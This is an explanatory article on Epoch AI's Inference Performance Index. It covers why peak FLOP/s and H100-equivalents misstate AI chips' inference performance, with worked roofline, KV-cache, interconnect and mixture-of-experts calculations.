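# Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index: measuring AI chips for inference beyond FLOP/s

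## What Epoch changed in November 2026, and what it counted before

On 9 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a measure of how well AI hardware runs trained models, in a report by Jason Li. Running a trained model is called inference, as opposed to training, which produces the model. Before the index, Epoch had compared AI chips mainly by FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part) that a chip can perform per second.

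In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) set out to compare hardware by its memory and the communication between chips as well as by its arithmetic. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explained the change in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, by noting that inference performance can improve much more from chip to chip than FLOP/s figures suggest. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard point of comparison. On the index, it has roughly 25 times an H100's capacity for the work of AI agents, according to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a company blog post by Nexithon Technologies. On 18 November, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to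 chip sales and compared that growth with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, maintains free public databases of AI models, chips, data centers and chip sales. Epoch says the Stanford AI Index, the UK government and major policy institutions cite its research, so the unit it chooses carries over into others' estimates of who has how much AI hardware.

### What happens when a model runs

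A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference uses them without changing them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, a publicly downloadable model with about a trillion weights.

How much room the weights take depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the hardware spends on each number. At 16 bits apiece, a trillion weights fill two terabytes. At 8 bits they fill one, and at 4 bits half of one. Fewer bits cost some precision, but they also let a chip work faster: as a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the operations per second. Two 8-bit formats matter here, FP8 for floating-point numbers and INT8 for whole numbers. (An operation on whole numbers is strictly not a FLOP, which is why some specifications use OP/s or TOP/s instead. Epoch's count treats the two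 alike.)

The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. Nvidia sells the GB200, the GB300's immediate predecessor, in racks of 72 chips with 13.4 terabytes of HBM in total, or about 186 gigabytes per chip. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 needs at least three of these chips just to hold its weights. Chips that share a model must keep exchanging partial results over the interconnect, the set of links between them. Nvidia usually connects H100s by its fastest links in groups of eight, while in the newer racks it connects all 72 chips this way.

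Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, each about the length of a short word. Inference on a request has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and compute intermediate results for each one. Every later token will need these results, so the chips store them in the key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again. For Kimi K2.6, an input of 8,000 tokens produces a cache of about 280 megabytes. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips have to read the weights and the request's whole KV cache from memory again. Prefill therefore tends to keep the arithmetic units busy, while decode tends to leave them waiting for data.

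Serving many requests together eases this. If a group of chips handles a hundred requests at once, one pass through the weights serves all hundred. The number of requests in progress is the batch size, and raising it raises total output, up to a point. The savings don't extend to the KV caches, because each request has its own, and they all share the same memory. A larger batch also makes each step take longer, so each user receives output more slowly. Engineers call this per-user speed interactivity and measure it in tokens per second per user. Providers have to keep it high enough for users, and in its May essay Epoch assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens per second.

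People also use models differently now. An AI agent completes a task through many successive model calls, reading files, running programs and acting on the results. Nearly every call repeats the session's history and adds a little new material at the end, so most of each request comes from the cache. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from recorded coding sessions of this kind. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, describes the first dataset as 393 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in which the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 320 input tokens for each output token.

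In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) put the share of input already in the KV cache above 95% and argue that long, multi-turn agentic work now dominates production inference. At a 95% hit rate, the median request has about 7,000 tokens left to prefill. The other 135,000 need hardly any new computation, but their cached results must stay in accessible memory, and the chips must read them for every token they generate. In Kimi K2.6, a cache for 142,000 tokens would take about 5 gigabytes, nearly eighteen times as much as the cache for the 8,000-token request. This kind of agentic workload relies heavily on memory and comparatively little on the arithmetic units, which are what FLOP/s describes.

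### The H100-equivalent

Epoch's older unit rests on one property of a chip, its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, expressed as a multiple of the H100's:

$$
\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second}}{\text{H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second}} \times \text{number of chips}
$$

"Peak" means the maker's stated maximum. "Dense" excludes a higher figure that some makers advertise, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. The H100's dense figure is about 1,979 trillion operations per second.

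Google's TPUv7, the seventh generation of its AI chip, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates about one and a half of Amazon's slower Trainium2 chips with one H100e. It estimates that two campuses Amazon runs for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, or around 870,000 H100e.

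| Chip | 8-bit speed, H100 = 1 | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 1.5 million (sold by end of 2025) | 3.75 million |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 1 million (illustration) | 2.3 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 600,000 (made in 2025) | 460,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.3 million (two campuses) | 870,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 200,000 (made in 2025) | 70,000 |

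The Huawei rows took the most guesswork. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, and its 8-bit speed is double that. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is also double the 16-bit rating, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, or a little over three quarters of an H100. They then simulate the possible speeds and production numbers together and estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000.

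Epoch uses each chip's maximum rating at 8 bits "or greater", so a chip with no 8-bit mode is counted at its 16-bit speed, and a chip's faster 4-bit mode is ignored. There is a decent case for stopping at 8 bits. It is the narrowest format that most makers' chips from the last few years share, and counting at 4 bits would favor the newest Nvidia chips for a mode that many rivals lack. Measuring against a reference chip makes the totals easier to understand. Most people who follow the industry have some idea what a data center with 100,000 H100s is, while the same total in operations per second has more than twenty digits.

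Weighting chips by speed also shows changes that a simple count of chips would miss. Epoch AI estimated on its *AI chips* page on 4 November 2026 that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, raised its shipments by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5 as Broadcom moved to more powerful models.

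That estimate came out five days before the index, which has not replaced the older unit. Li's insight of 18 November reports growth in both 8-bit compute and inference capacity, as answers to different questions. Epoch still describes its chip-sales database, updated on 24 November, as a source of estimates of compute, power and spending. The newsletter of 11 November presents the index as a better way to measure inference capacity, but it also reports the growth of world computing capacity on the old basis. Comparing the two sets of figures requires checking the unit, because the index uses a GB300 as its reference chip and the older count uses an H100.

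### Why Epoch would keep a count of operations

Peak FLOP/s is a practical measure because nearly every maker publishes it. Epoch's hardware database covers more than 180 AI chips, and anyone can look up the peak speed of most of them without buying one. Measured inference speeds exist for far fewer chips, and they depend on the tester's choice of model, software and settings. The published data has gaps, including one for the 910C, but Epoch could fill that one with a single assumption about a ratio.

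The count is also additive. Given a list of chips and how many of each a company sold, one multiplies and sums. Epoch AI calculates the performance that buyers got per dollar in each quarter in just this way:

$$
\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{n_1 T_1 + n_2 T_2 + \dots}{n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 + \dots}
$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of chips of the first type that makers sold in the quarter, $p_1$ is the price of one such chip, and $T_1$ is its total processing performance, or TPP. For the second type, the same quantities are $n_2$, $p_2$ and $T_2$, and so on. TPP, which US export controls use, is related to FLOP/s. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip doesn't score higher by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The numerator is the total performance sold, and the denominator is the total spending. Calculating them doesn't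 require knowing where the chips went or what their owners did with them.

Much of what outsiders want to know about AI hardware depends on sums like this. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch has also estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Such sums can also separate the causes of growth. The peak 16-bit speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, because the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

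Inference capacity is harder to add up. A group of 72 linked chips serving one large model can do more than nine separate groups of eight. To total a country's inference capacity, one would have to know or assume how the chips' owners linked them. Epoch's country and company figures rest on customs records and earnings reports, which rarely include that information.

For training, the count measures roughly the right thing. A training run processes very large numbers of tokens in parallel, much as prefill does, so the chips use each weight many times each time they fetch it, and arithmetic usually takes most of the time. Researchers also state the size of a training run in FLOP. Dividing that total by the FLOP/s the cluster actually achieves, which is only a share of its peak, gives the length of the run in seconds, and there is no equally simple calculation for a chatbot.

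### Where the count goes wrong

Well-tuned workloads typically use 35 to 50% of a chip's rated FLOP/s and poorly tuned ones 10 to 20%, so a total in peak FLOP/s overstates the work the chips could do by at least a factor of two. Critics often begin with this shortfall, but it affects H100e less because H100e is a ratio. If every chip fell short of its rating by the same proportion, the shortfall would cancel and the comparison would still hold. The comparison becomes less reliable when some chips fall shorter than others, or when a chip that does well on one workload does badly on the next. These differences are likely during decode, because the arithmetic units then spend much of their time idle, and how long they idle depends on parts of the machine that H100e leaves out.

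The GB200 and GB300 have the same rated speed at 8 bits, so they have the same value in H100e. But by the specifications in Epoch's May essay, a rack of GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and can perform 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, while a rack of GB200s has 13.4 terabytes and can perform 720 quadrillion. Those differences matter to someone serving a hundred long agent sessions from 4-bit weights. H100e also leaves out the interconnect. Nvidia sells the GB300's silicon in eight-chip servers too, under the name B300, and the B300 and GB300 have the same value in H100e regardless of how well each runs a model too big for a few chips.

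Data center owners can also get more useful output from their hardware without changing its FLOP/s rating. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia presented Rubin CPX, a system that runs prefill on one set of chips and decode on another, so that each set can specialize.

Some chips are designed very differently from Nvidia's. Groq's processors have no HBM and keep the model in memory on the chip. The latest moves data at about 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a GB200. FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company, builds its processor around a larger unit of calculation than the usual matrix multiplication, so it is debatable whether one of its operations is the same amount of work as one of Nvidia's. These designs make chips hard to compare by FLOP/s, but comparing them by HBM bandwidth instead would give Groq's chip a score of zero.

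One response, from a proposal for finer-grained tracking of compute, is to replace the single measure with a separate model of progress for each type of chip and its bottlenecks. The models would cover the architecture, the design and manufacturing process, and how operators deploy the finished hardware. This would probably capture developments that a single number would not show, such as a new kind of memory. But it would take a great deal of work, and at least one sympathetic reader has warned that such a broad and deep project would soon exhaust its resources. Separate models also don't produce a total, which is needed to answer the questions about countries and companies.

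Another suggestion takes the opposite approach and replaces the FLOP with a more universal unit. An operation on 4-bit numbers has at most 16 possible results, and one on 64-bit numbers has at most $2^{64}$, so one could measure computing in bits of uncertainty resolved per second and put every format on one scale. That would be better than adding up unlike operations, but it does not obviously help with inference, because a chip waiting on its memory would still run far below its maximum rate. Li's index falls between the two proposals. It keeps a single number per type of hardware, but it has to fix in advance what work the hardware is supposed to do.

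### What Epoch already knew about memory

Epoch had known about the gap between arithmetic and memory for years. Its 2023 study of trends in machine-learning hardware found that chips' computational performance doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth, the number of bytes they can read from memory per second, doubled only every 4.1 years. At those rates, computational performance grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth a little over 5-fold. The number of operations a chip could perform for each byte it read therefore doubled roughly every five years.

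Those older figures are a poor guide to 2026. If arithmetic always grew faster than memory, FLOP/s would overstate the inference performance of new chips. Li found that it understated the GB300's, and by May 2026 Epoch already reported that the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing faster than their total compute. Because FLOP/s can err in either direction, a standard discount cannot correct it.

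In the May essay, Epoch moved from counting chips to estimating how many output tokens per second the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, taking into account both arithmetic and memory bandwidth. It estimated 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 500 million for requests with 128,000. The chips and their H100e total were the same in both cases, so a unit that describes only the chip could not have shown this forty-fold difference.

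The essay's conclusion about growth, however, is hard to square with the November report. The essay found that inference capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as compute, and that the length of requests made little difference. If so, FLOP/s would have been a good guide to the trend. I suspect much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions.

The May calculation assumed that every request required prefill of its whole input, which takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas real agent sessions read most of their input from the cache. It also assumed that every chip was in a rack of 72, and it included the time for communication between chips in a general allowance for inefficiency, so it could not reflect gains from better links.

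The specification sheets themselves show that something more than a missing entry is at stake. Here are the H100 and the GB300 on the properties that matter for inference, with Nvidia's published figures for the H100 and those in Epoch's May essay for the GB300's 4-bit speed and memory:

| Property | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | about 5,000 trillion | 2.5 |
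| Peak dense 4-bit operations per second | no 4-bit mode; 8-bit speed at best | 15,000 trillion | 7.6 |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 8 | 72 | 9 |

Memory bandwidth, which critics of FLOP/s often cite, has grown by almost exactly the same factor as 8-bit speed, so swapping one for the other would change almost nothing. No single row comes near the factor of 25 that Nexithon Technologies report from the index. Multiplying rows together doesn't give 25 either, since capacity, bandwidth and group size alone would give nearly 80. A figure of 25 can only come from how these properties limit one another while a model is running, which a specification sheet does not show.

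## Theory: why memory and links between chips limit inference

A chip that runs a language model fetches numbers from memory and calculates with them. Good software overlaps the two jobs, so the slower one sets the pace. Which one is slower depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. Intensity times memory bandwidth is the rate at which the memory can keep the arithmetic units supplied, and a chip can exceed neither that rate nor its own peak:

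$$
\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})
$$

Engineers call this the roofline rule because a graph of attainable speed against intensity rises in a straight line, then flattens at the peak. On the sloping part, faster arithmetic units don't increase speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends the rule to customers for checking how well a chip suits a workload.

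According to Nvidia's datasheet, the H100 has 80 GB of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a dense 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The corner of its roofline is the speed divided by the bandwidth, or about 590 operations per byte.

### A 70-billion-weight model on one H100

Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each. The weights fill 70 GB. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 140 billion operations. During decode, with a single request in progress, the H100 needs

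$$
\frac{70 \text{ GB}}{3.35 \text{ TB/s}} \approx 21 \text{ ms to read the weights,} \qquad \frac{140 \times 10^{9}}{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}\text{ per second}} \approx 0.07 \text{ ms to calculate.}
$$

The chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second. At that rate, its arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time, because the chip performs two operations for each byte it reads from memory and would need to perform 590 to keep them fully busy.

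Batching raises the intensity, because a weight that the chip has fetched once can serve every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

$$
b^{*} = \frac{p\,C}{2B}
$$

Here $p$ is the number of bytes per weight, $C$ is the chip's peak operations per second and $B$ is its memory bandwidth. For the H100 at 8 bits, this gives a batch size of 295. The result doesn't depend on the model's size, so an 8-billion-weight model needs the same batch. In principle, the chip could serve 295 users at 48 tokens per second each, the same speed a single user would get, for a total of about 14,000. Beyond 295, a bigger batch makes each user wait longer without increasing the total.

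In prefill, all 295 tokens can come from one person's prompt. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that prefill multiplies a matrix by a matrix, while decoding a single request multiplies a matrix by a vector. In our example, reading the weights for an 8,000-token prompt takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 570, so compute limits prefill for all but very short prompts.

Erdil estimates that decode at practical speeds uses about 17% of an H100's arithmetic capacity for a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, and expects prefill to use 50% or more. An input token should therefore cost about a third as much as an output token, which was roughly the ratio of OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024.

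### The H20, a slower chip that decodes faster

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. Those rules capped arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, so the chip is close to a controlled experiment on the roofline rule. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), the H20 has 96 GB of memory and up to 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth but only 296 trillion operations per second, so the H100 is rated 6.68 times as fast at arithmetic.

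Another Nvidia chip, the H200, varies the memory and leaves the arithmetic alone. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the same 1,979 trillion operations per second as the H100, with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second. Here are all three running the 70-billion-weight model, by the arithmetic above:

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in H100e | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Time to read the weights | 20.9 ms | 14.6 ms | 17.5 ms |
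| Tokens per second, one request | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| Batch that balances reading and arithmetic | 295 | 206 | 37 |
| Prefill of 8,000 tokens | 0.57 s | 0.57 s | 3.8 s |
| Memory left after the weights | 10 GB | 71 GB | 26 GB |

With one request, the H20 is about 19% faster than the H100, which has nearly seven times its rated speed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put the H20's advantage in language-model inference at over 20%. The H20 loses this advantage at about 44 requests, when its arithmetic takes as long as the H100's weight reads. The H100's lead then grows with the batch until, at 295 requests, it is 6.7 times as fast, the full ratio of the two chips' rated speeds.

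A small test reported by BestHub, a technology site, supports the same conclusion. It ran Llama 2 13B, an older and smaller model, on single chips with 16 requests at a time. Averaged over three combinations of input and output length, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100. It was slower in prefill, so users waited longer for the first token, but faster in decode. One test of one small model is weak evidence, but the result is hard to reconcile with the H20's rating of 0.15.

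### Why the KV cache spoils the large batch

The batch of 295 would bring the H100 close to its rated speed if the weights were all it had to store and read. Measured gains from batching are smaller than this predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) summarizes a study by Zhuang and colleagues, *WiNGPT*, in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests on Nvidia's A800 chips cut the cost per token 2.6-fold. The cost would have fallen sixfold if it came only from reading the weights.

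Much of the difficulty comes from the KV cache. Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, has 80 layers. In each layer it stores two lists of 128 numbers, a key and a value, for each of 8 "heads", the parallel units of the attention mechanism that relates a token to earlier ones. At 8 bits per number, one token of text takes up

$$
2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 80 = 163{,}840 \text{ bytes,}
$$

or about 164 KB. The 10 GB that remain on the H100 after the weights hold about 61,000 tokens. Divided among 295 requests, that is 207 tokens each, barely enough for a short email and a reply. If each request has 8,000 tokens, its cache takes up 1.3 GB and only seven requests fit. They receive about 42 tokens per second each, or 300 in total, which is a long way from 14,000.

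A larger memory would help only up to a point, because the chip also has to read each request's cache for every new token, and batching doesn't reduce those reads per request. With very large batches, the weight reads become negligible and the intensity approaches the ratio of one request's operations to the bytes in its cache. For inputs of 8,000 tokens, that ratio is about 120 operations per byte, so the H100 could reach only a fifth of its peak however much memory it had. For inputs longer than roughly 1,500 tokens, no batch is large enough to reach 590 operations per byte.

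For very long inputs, attention makes up nearly all the work, and Erdil shows that the intensity then depends on just two things:

$$
\text{intensity} \le \frac{2g}{p}
$$

The group size $g$ is the number of attention heads that share one stored key and value, and $p$ is now the number of bytes per stored number. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values, so $g$ is 8. At 8 bits, the limit is therefore 16 operations per byte, less than 3% of what an H100 needs to reach peak. Models without sharing would stay below 1% of peak. A model would need groups of about 100 heads to escape the limit by sharing alone.

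Erdil uses Mistral Large 2 as an example, a dense model with 123 billion weights and a group size of 12. At 16 bits, its cache grows by about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of input, the chips read 36 GB of cache for each output token of each request, and at batches larger than seven, the caches take up more memory than the model's weights. At 2 dollars an hour per H100, the cache reads alone cost about 6 dollars per million output tokens.

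Model designers can reduce the memory that long inputs need. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses keys and values into a shorter list of numbers, and Erdil puts its cache at about 60 KB per token. The compression multiplies the arithmetic of attention by about four, and inference with such models often becomes limited by arithmetic again at inputs as short as ten thousand tokens. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 KB per token, based on the cache size Epoch gives. Whether memory is the bottleneck on long inputs therefore depends on the model, so any comparison of chips on long inputs has to assume one.

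### Dividing a model among chips

Since the useful batch does not fit on one H100, the owner has to spread the model over several. The most direct way is tensor parallelism, which cuts each weight matrix into pieces and gives each chip one piece. The chips read their pieces at the same time, so eight of them behave somewhat like one chip with eight times the bandwidth. But each chip holds only part of each result, so before the next multiplication the chips have to send one another their partial results and add them up, which is called an all-reduce.

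Linking eight H100s raises throughput much more than eightfold over a single chip. Together they have 640 GB of memory and store the 70 GB of weights only once, which leaves 570 GB for caches. That is enough for 434 requests of 8,000 tokens, compared with 56 on eight chips that each store the whole model. Allowing for the fixed delays described below, the linked group writes about 15,500 tokens per second, and the eight separate chips about 2,400. Interactivity is somewhat lower on the linked group, at about 36 tokens per second per request instead of 42.

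The main obstacle to linking hundreds of chips is latency, the delay before an exchange starts, however little data it carries. Erdil uses figures from Nvidia's communication software, in which an all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start, plus 1.2 for each further chip within a server and 10 for each doubling of the number of servers. Each all-reduce involves only about the square root of the number of chips, because splitting the matrices along both dimensions is efficient. Starting each calculation takes another 4 microseconds. Each delay is short, but they add up because a single token requires four exchanges in each of 80 layers, or 320 in total.

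Here is what Erdil's formula gives for the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, with one short request and the H100's full rated bandwidth:

| H100s | Reading weights | Fixed delays | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 45 |
| 2 | 10.4 ms | 3.6 ms | 71 |
| 4 | 5.2 ms | 3.8 ms | 110 |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 148 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 5.8 ms | 142 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 9.0 ms | 108 |

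With 64 chips, reading the weights takes almost no time, yet the output is slower than with eight. The best row isn't a reliable guide to the exact group size, since Erdil's full model also searches over ways of dividing the work and puts the fastest group for this language model at 24 H100s, producing 152 tokens per second. In both calculations, adding chips beyond some number slows the output, so the useful group size is limited even for an owner who doesn't care about cost.

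The bandwidth of the links matters when the batch is large, because each request adds its own partial results to the exchanges between chips, while weight reads stay the same. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its server but only 50 to chips in other servers. (Nvidia advertises 900 within the server by adding the two directions together.) In Erdil's example, a batch of 100 per chip adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce, more than doubling the time it takes. Providers who want fast output therefore often run batches well below 295, even though this leaves arithmetic units idle.

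Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. Each chip holds a consecutive set of layers and passes the token's intermediate results to the next chip. The chips work on a given token in turn, so the token isn't produced any faster. Data parallelism, which runs separate copies of the model on separate chips, serves more users with no communication between the copies. Epoch AI concluded that the only practical reason to prefer a pipeline is that the model doesn't otherwise fit in memory, which is rare on Nvidia hardware but common on Groq's. The Groq chip in Erdil's paper has about 230 megabytes of memory, so our 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them.

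#### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now avoid using all their weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, and a small router inside each layer picks a few experts for each token. This saves arithmetic, but in a large batch different tokens pick different experts. If a model uses one expert in $s$ and its choices are random, the share of experts that a batch of $b$ tokens touches is

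$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^{b}
$$

If a model activates one in 32 of its experts for each token, a single token uses 3% of them and a batch of 100 uses 96%. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model, yet each expert processes only about three tokens. To give every expert 295 tokens, the batch would have to exceed 9,000, far more than the caches of a few chips could hold. Serving such a model efficiently therefore requires a large group of chips.

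Models like this usually run with expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. In every layer, each token's intermediate results travel to the chips with the chosen experts, and the experts' outputs travel back. Suppose a model has 60 layers, uses 8 experts per token and represents a token by 10,000 numbers at 16 bits. If no two chosen experts share a chip, each token generates about 19 megabytes of traffic. A chip handling 100 tokens at once would send 1.9 gigabytes per step. That takes about 4 milliseconds at 450 gigabytes per second and 38 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. At the slower speed, the transfers alone exceed the 29 milliseconds available per token for a user who expects 35 tokens per second.

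Racks such as the GB200's avoid slower connections by joining 72 chips with fast links. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 900 gigabytes per second per chip inside the rack. For the B300, which comes in eight-chip servers, it lists 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for connections beyond the server.

Mixture-of-experts models put a heavy load on the links because they need many chips. Over the same number of chips, expert parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism, according to Erdil, because its traffic stops growing once there are more chips than active experts. Routing can also be less random than the estimate assumes, so an operator can reduce traffic by putting experts that often work together on the same chip. These models also tend to have fewer layers, which means fewer delays per token. Epoch AI compares Mixtral 8x22B, which has 140 billion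 weights in 56 layers, with Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

### Erdil's model of speed and cost

Erdil wrote the June 2025 paper at Epoch AI to give engineers a roofline for a whole inference service instead of a single chip. The paper's program takes a model's architecture and a chip's specifications, tries different batch sizes, group sizes and ways to divide the work, and finds the fastest output available at each cost per token. Its main equation takes the longer of reading time and arithmetic time, as the roofline does, then adds the time for communication and fixed delays.

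A simplified version, for short inputs and links with unlimited bandwidth, has a solution on paper. With $N$ chips, the time per token is

$$
t = 2 L r h\,(\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{p\,W}{N B}
$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $r$ the number of all-reduces per layer, $h$ the delay between neighboring chips (about a microsecond) and $W$ the number of weights. Adding chips shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best group size, and from it, for large models, the shortest possible time:

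$$
N^{*} = \left(\frac{p\,W}{L r h B}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad t_{\min} \approx 3\,(L r h)^{2/3} \left(\frac{p\,W}{B}\right)^{1/3}
$$

Top speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes output 26% faster, while halving the delay between chips makes it 59% faster. Larger models also have more layers, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights. With this included, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast.

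Both relationships fit the data surprisingly well. Google researchers measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Groq's chips have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so by the cube-root rule they should be 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 they were generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips.

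Erdil concludes that for fast decode with short inputs, latency in the links between chips is a bigger constraint than memory bandwidth. In the single-chip example, speed was proportional to bandwidth because the number of chips was fixed. When an owner can choose the number of chips that gives the highest speed, faster memory reduces the number needed, so much of the benefit is a smaller group of chips. Comparing Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100, Erdil finds that each generation raised speed at a given cost by about 25% and halved the number of chips required. The result is about how fast text can appear for one user and doesn't estimate how much text a stock of chips can produce.

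Software can reduce the delay. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, keeping those that pass a statistical test. The output has the same distribution as the large model's own, but the large model runs less often. If the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, Erdil's model predicts 1.7 times the speed for Llama 3 70B at a given cost, and twice the speed for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Without speculative decoding or a similar technique, Erdil's model predicts a lower speed for Llama 3 70B than the best provider had already reached.

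The paper mostly assumes a well-run service, in which chips sustain 70% of their rated arithmetic speed and 75% of their memory bandwidth, memory reads overlap perfectly with calculation, and there are always enough requests. But Erdil pessimistically assumes that communication never overlaps with anything else, which makes large groups of chips look worse than they might with clever software. The model ignores the extra communication that attention can require, treats all inputs in a batch as equally long and routes tokens to experts at random.

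Erdil's claim that the model reproduces many facts without "fudge factors" is fair for the curves of speed against cost. But the point on a curve where a provider will operate depends on how highly customers value speed, and Erdil sets that parameter to agree with market data, using 3 in some calculations and 4 in others. The hardware in the model is also dated, since it includes H100s in servers of eight but nothing from the Blackwell generation.

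### What long, reused inputs change

AI agents send long inputs that mostly repeat earlier requests, which changes the bottleneck. The median request in the recorded coding sessions has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. With the Llama 3 70B layout at 8 bits, prefilling the whole input would take about 23 seconds of one H100's time at peak speed, more than half of it for attention. If 95% of the input is already in the cache, prefilling the remaining 7,100 tokens takes 1.8 seconds.

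Decode takes the same chip time with or without reuse. The chips read the request's 23 GB cache 444 times, at 7 milliseconds of chip time per read, for a total of 3.1 seconds. Arithmetic therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the time without reuse, but with reuse most of the time goes to memory reads. Epoch's May 2026 estimate included a full prefill of every input, so it largely measured arithmetic.

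A cache can be reused only if the chips can reach it when the agent's next call arrives. According to SemiAnalysis, operators therefore have to send each conversation to the chips that hold its history or move the history between servers. When HBM runs out, they transfer caches to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives. Moving a 23 GB cache over a link of 50 gigabytes per second takes about half a second, while recomputing it would take more than 20 seconds of an H100's time.

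Sources disagree somewhat over whether memory capacity matters, as distinct from memory bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the roofline model leaves out the limit set by capacity, and that in agent inference a system can use little of its arithmetic speed and bandwidth because its memory is full. It lists interconnect bandwidth as the next bottleneck. Erdil had argued that capacity seldom matters on Nvidia hardware. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its 80 GB, so it couldn't use a larger memory at speeds above about 41 tokens per second.

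Erdil's argument is sound for data that the chip reads at every step, but *Heterogeneous Computing* probably has the stronger argument for agents. An agent often stops to run a program or wait for a test, and meanwhile its cache takes up memory even though the chip isn't reading it. Capacity also matters for active requests at lower speeds, including the 35 tokens per second in Epoch's essay.

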